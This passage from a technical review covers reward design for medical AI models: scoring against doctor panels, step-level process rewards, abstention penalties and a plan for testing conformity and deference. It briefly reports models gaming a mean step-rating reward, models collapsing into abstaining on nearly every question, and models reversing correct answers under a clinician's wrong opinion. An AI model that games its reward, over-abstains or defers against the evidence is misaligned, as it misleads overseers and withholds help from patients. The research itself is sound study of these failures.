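$$\sum_k (q_k - v_k)^2 + 1 - \sum_k v_k^2$$

where $q_k$ is the probability reported for diagnosis $k$ and $v_k$ is the share of doctors who chose it. The last column of the table gives the penalty if a scan later shows a dissection.

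| Report: heart attack, dissection, embolism | Credit by commonest answer | Brier penalty against the panel | Brier penalty against the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Scoring against the most common answer rewards certainty about a heart attack, even though half the panel disagreed. The Brier score against the panel rewards reporting the 5-4-1 split, which keeps dissection as a possible diagnosis and might prompt the scan. But it still measures agreement with the experts. A model with good grounds for putting dissection at 80% would score worse than one that copied the panel, and only the scan would show that it was better.

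With a proper scoring rule, this reward needs only one randomly chosen doctor's vote per case, rather than ten, because the model's average reward is highest when it reports the share of doctors who would vote that way. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Judging with Confidence*, using preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. They trained one model by reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each, and another by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. The mean squared error in predicting the split in votes was 0.076 for the reinforcement learning model and 0.097 for the SFT model.

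The two models differed in training method as well as data, so the gain may not come entirely from the larger number of pairs. A simpler correction, which rescales an untrained model's probabilities, reached 0.084 and had slightly better calibration. The votes came from a language model playing different personas, and real doctors may disagree in less predictable ways.

A model should predict which answer most raters chose as well as how much they disagreed. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that if 20% of raters said yes, a prediction of 80% has exactly the right variance but gets the majority opinion wrong.

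Training can also reward a model for giving several diagnoses at once, so that it doesn't have to choose between the conventional answer and its own. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues in this way. The model gives three diagnoses with a confidence for each, and earns a point for every correct one, minus the average Brier penalty. On DDXPlus, a set of diagnostic cases that can each have several acceptable diagnoses, it scored 0.77 for correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.65 for three answers sampled from a model trained to give one. The accuracy of the first-listed diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%. The method therefore suits a doctor who wants a list of possibilities to rule out better than one who will act on the first diagnosis listed.

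### Rewarding reasoning without fixing the conclusion

A process reward scores the steps of an argument and can leave the conclusion unscored. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared a process reward with the majority-vote reward described earlier. A second medical model rated each step's probability of being correct, and the lowest rating became the reward. An answer the program could not read earned zero. Neither method used the correct answers, and both trained the model on the test questions. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.5% on four medical question sets before training, 67.1% after training with the majority vote and 74.0% after training with the step ratings.

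Fan and colleagues traced the weakness of majority voting to the small number of possible answers. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, majority-vote training steadily improved accuracy. When they offered four options for the same problems, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. With only four options, many different mistakes lead to the same letter, so wrong answers are more likely to match. A clinical case with three or four plausible diagnoses probably has the same weakness.

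Using the lowest step rating as the reward prevents a model from raising its reward by adding easy steps. For example, if four steps are rated 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, their mean is 0.73. Adding eight easy steps rated 0.95 raises the mean to 0.88, but the minimum stays at 0.2. When Fan and colleagues used the mean, the models exploited it, and accuracy fell as the reward approached its maximum.

The same rule could penalise dissent even when it is correct. The step-rating model learned from judgements based on guidelines and medical literature. If the step rated 0.2 is correct but contradicts usual practice, the whole argument earns a quarter of the reward for a conventional argument with every step rated 0.8. *C-MIG* (2026) argues more generally that a teacher model's competence limits the rewards it can give. It instead scores a step by how likely a fixed reference model is to find the correct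 answer afterwards. With outcome labels, an unconventional step would then earn credit if it led towards the truth, as long as the reference model could recognise its importance. *FaithMed* (2026) judges whether each step is faithful to the available evidence and compares it with other steps taken in similar situations.

### Credit for abstaining or referring

A model that is unsure whether to trust the experts or its own reasoning could decline to answer and refer the case. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) set the reward at 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the model's chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. They trained five copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions, each with a different $\lambda$. Four of them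 performed as follows.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Confidence needed | Questions answered | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 21.9% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% | 5.2% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% | 0.9% | 87.0% |

With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 99.6% of questions. The $\lambda = 1$ model tended to abstain on harder questions. On those it usually declined, the model trained without a penalty was right 37.6% of the time, compared with 50.1% overall. Before this training, raising the penalty stated in the prompt from 1 to 5 barely changed the abstention rate, which went from 6.6% to 5.9%.

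Small changes in the reward can have large effects. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the reward at 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varied the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Abstentions, Granite (2 billion parameters) | Abstentions, Qwen3 (4 billion) | Wrong answers, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
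| 0 | 78% | 16% | 27.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 41% | 10.3% |

The test had only about 100 questions, but Granite's change from rarely abstaining to always abstaining is far too large to be chance. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can happen under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If seven of eight samples are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, and any abstention reward above −1 gives the same figure. Once all eight samples abstain, every advantage is zero and the model cannot learn to answer again. A fixed abstention reward of 0 also sets the confidence threshold at 50% for every question, as *TIAR* (2026) notes, whether the question concerns a sprained ankle or a torn aorta.

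Abstaining can also hide a useful disagreement. A model that assigns a 70% probability to the doctor being wrong would report the disagreement at $\lambda = 2$ but abstain at $\lambda = 5$, and the case might then be referred to the same doctor. Reporting a probability instead avoids this and lets each user choose a threshold. On mathematics, however, Mohamadi and colleagues found that trained abstention scored better than a cut-off on stated confidence whenever errors carried a penalty.

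A referral is more helpful if it explains the doubt. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 0.3 for abstaining on a question that cannot be answered as asked and 1.0 for also giving the correct clarification. It subtracts 1 for refusing an answerable question. A clinical version could give the extra credit for naming the competing diagnosis and the test that would show which diagnosis is right.

### Experiments that isolate a reward term

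To find out what a reward term does, researchers have to train otherwise identical models with and without it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *KlinikeBench* to study the broader question of whether to reward more than the diagnosis. Clinicians wrote 333 simulated consultations in which a model questions a patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly but met all the clinicians' criteria in only 29.4%.

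Fang and colleagues then gave a 4-billion-parameter model SFT on successful consultations and continued with GRPO in two ways. One reward was 1 for a correct diagnosis. The other was

$$R = \frac{2D + W + A + H}{5}$$

where $D$, $W$ and $A$ are 1 for a correct diagnosis, all the required actions and the right details in those actions, and $H$ is the share of essential questions asked. Both runs used the same data in the same order. The results after 30 of the 315 planned steps, on 50 new cases, were as follows.

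| Training | All criteria met | Correct diagnosis | All required actions | Essential questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% | 3% | 39.7% |
| SFT | 8% | 39% | 33% | 77.5% |
| SFT, then diagnosis reward | 10% | 44% | 32% | 76.8% |
| SFT, then combined reward | 6% | 42% | 32% | 73.1% |

Neither reward clearly changed overall success. The 95% confidence interval for the change since SFT ran from −7 to +12 percentage points for the diagnosis reward and from −11 to +7 for the combined one. Detecting a rise from 8% to 12% with 80% power would take about 880 independent consultations per group. The combined reward also did not increase the share of essential questions asked, although it included a direct reward for asking them.

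The experiment has only limited relevance to dissent. The diagnosis is known because a clinician built the patient around it, but the required questions and actions are expert labels, so a model that reached the right diagnosis while skipping some of them would fail. Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee good care either, since the trained model passed one case despite making incoherent statements to the patient.

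In their study of formatting tricks, Bin Tarek and Beheshti fixed the weights at 1.0 for correctness, 0.5 for the penalty on revealing the answer early and 0.3 for the penalty on reasoning in the wrong place. They varied the detection thresholds but did not remove either penalty by itself, so the study does not separate their effects. Across the thresholds, the overall violation rate was 2% with the penalties and 13% without them. Nearly all the violations were reasoning in the wrong place, so the larger penalty, on revealing the answer early, had almost nothing to correct. Human raters preferred the new model's answers, but they compared them with answers from a model that had received no fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

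Researchers often publish reward weights without testing alternatives. Fang and colleagues counted the diagnosis twice and tried no other ratio. Hua and colleagues compared several versions of the diagnosis reward but give main results for only one size of each penalty and of the testing bonus. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) sets the balance between outcome and process at 0.5 so that both contribute equally. This is a reasonable starting point, but it is not evidence that equal weights work best. Testing alternatives matters because, in the abstention experiments, changing one number by 0.25 took Granite from answering most questions to declining most of them.

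### A test plan

An evaluator who can retrain the model should change one weight at a time. For an agreement reward, this could mean weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, with several runs at each and everything else the same. The runs at zero are essential because they show what the model does without the term. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can give very different weights the same effect on some questions, so the evaluator should normalise each term separately or leave out the division. Changing one weight at a time doesn't show how terms interact. An agreement reward might do harm only alongside an extremity penalty, and detecting this requires runs that vary both.

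A plot of predicted against observed risk can reveal the effect of a penalty on extreme predictions if it is detailed enough near 0% and 100%. With the penalty of weight 0.25 from the earlier examples, patients with a predicted risk of about 12% would have the event only 2% of the time. The plot should also show the number of patients in each risk band, because a model that never predicts a risk below 10% will have no points in that range. The bands near 0% and 100% need many patients. Among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 2%, chance alone would usually put the observed rate between about 1.1% and 2.9%, and among 100 there is a 13% chance of seeing no events. The plot does not detect poor discrimination, and with expert labels it shows only how well the model predicts expert opinion.

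Conformity is easiest to see in cases where later evidence proved the experts wrong. Suppose experts were wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. One model copies them every time. Another corrects 30 of their errors but makes 30 new ones where they were right. Both models are right in 900 cases, so they have the same overall accuracy. On the 100 cases the experts got wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 30%. On the other 900, they score 100% and 96.7%. Evaluators need both scores for each model, because a model that always contradicted the experts would score very well on the experts' errors alone.

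If doctors ordered a scan only when they suspected a dissection, the dissections they never suspected may be missing from the data. The best source of test cases is a group of patients who all had the definitive test. A single death proves little about a prognosis, so the evaluator has to compare predicted and observed rates across groups of similar patients. Even a well-chosen set misses errors that nobody has discovered, and it cannot show whether a model followed the experts because of the reward or because it lacked the knowledge to do better.

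Testing for deference requires a conversation. The evaluator takes cases that the model first answers correctly, introduces a clinician's wrong opinion and counts how often the model reverses its answer. As a control, a neutral request to reconsider shows how often the model changes its answer without hearing an opinion. In some trials, the wrong opinion should also appear in the initial notes, where doctors often record their suspicions. The test doesn't detect conformity, because it excludes cases where the model gave the conventional wrong answer from the start.

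The evaluator should also correctly challenge the model on cases it first got wrong, so that a stubborn model is not mistaken for an independent one. Some of these challenges should favour an unpopular diagnosis, because a model that accepts corrections towards the usual answer but resists equally well-supported corrections away from it is still conforming. Presenting each challenge with and without a new clinical finding helps show whether the model is responding to evidence or to authority. Simulated challenges may still not show how a model behaves with a real colleague, who may argue for longer or reveal the decisive finding only when asked.
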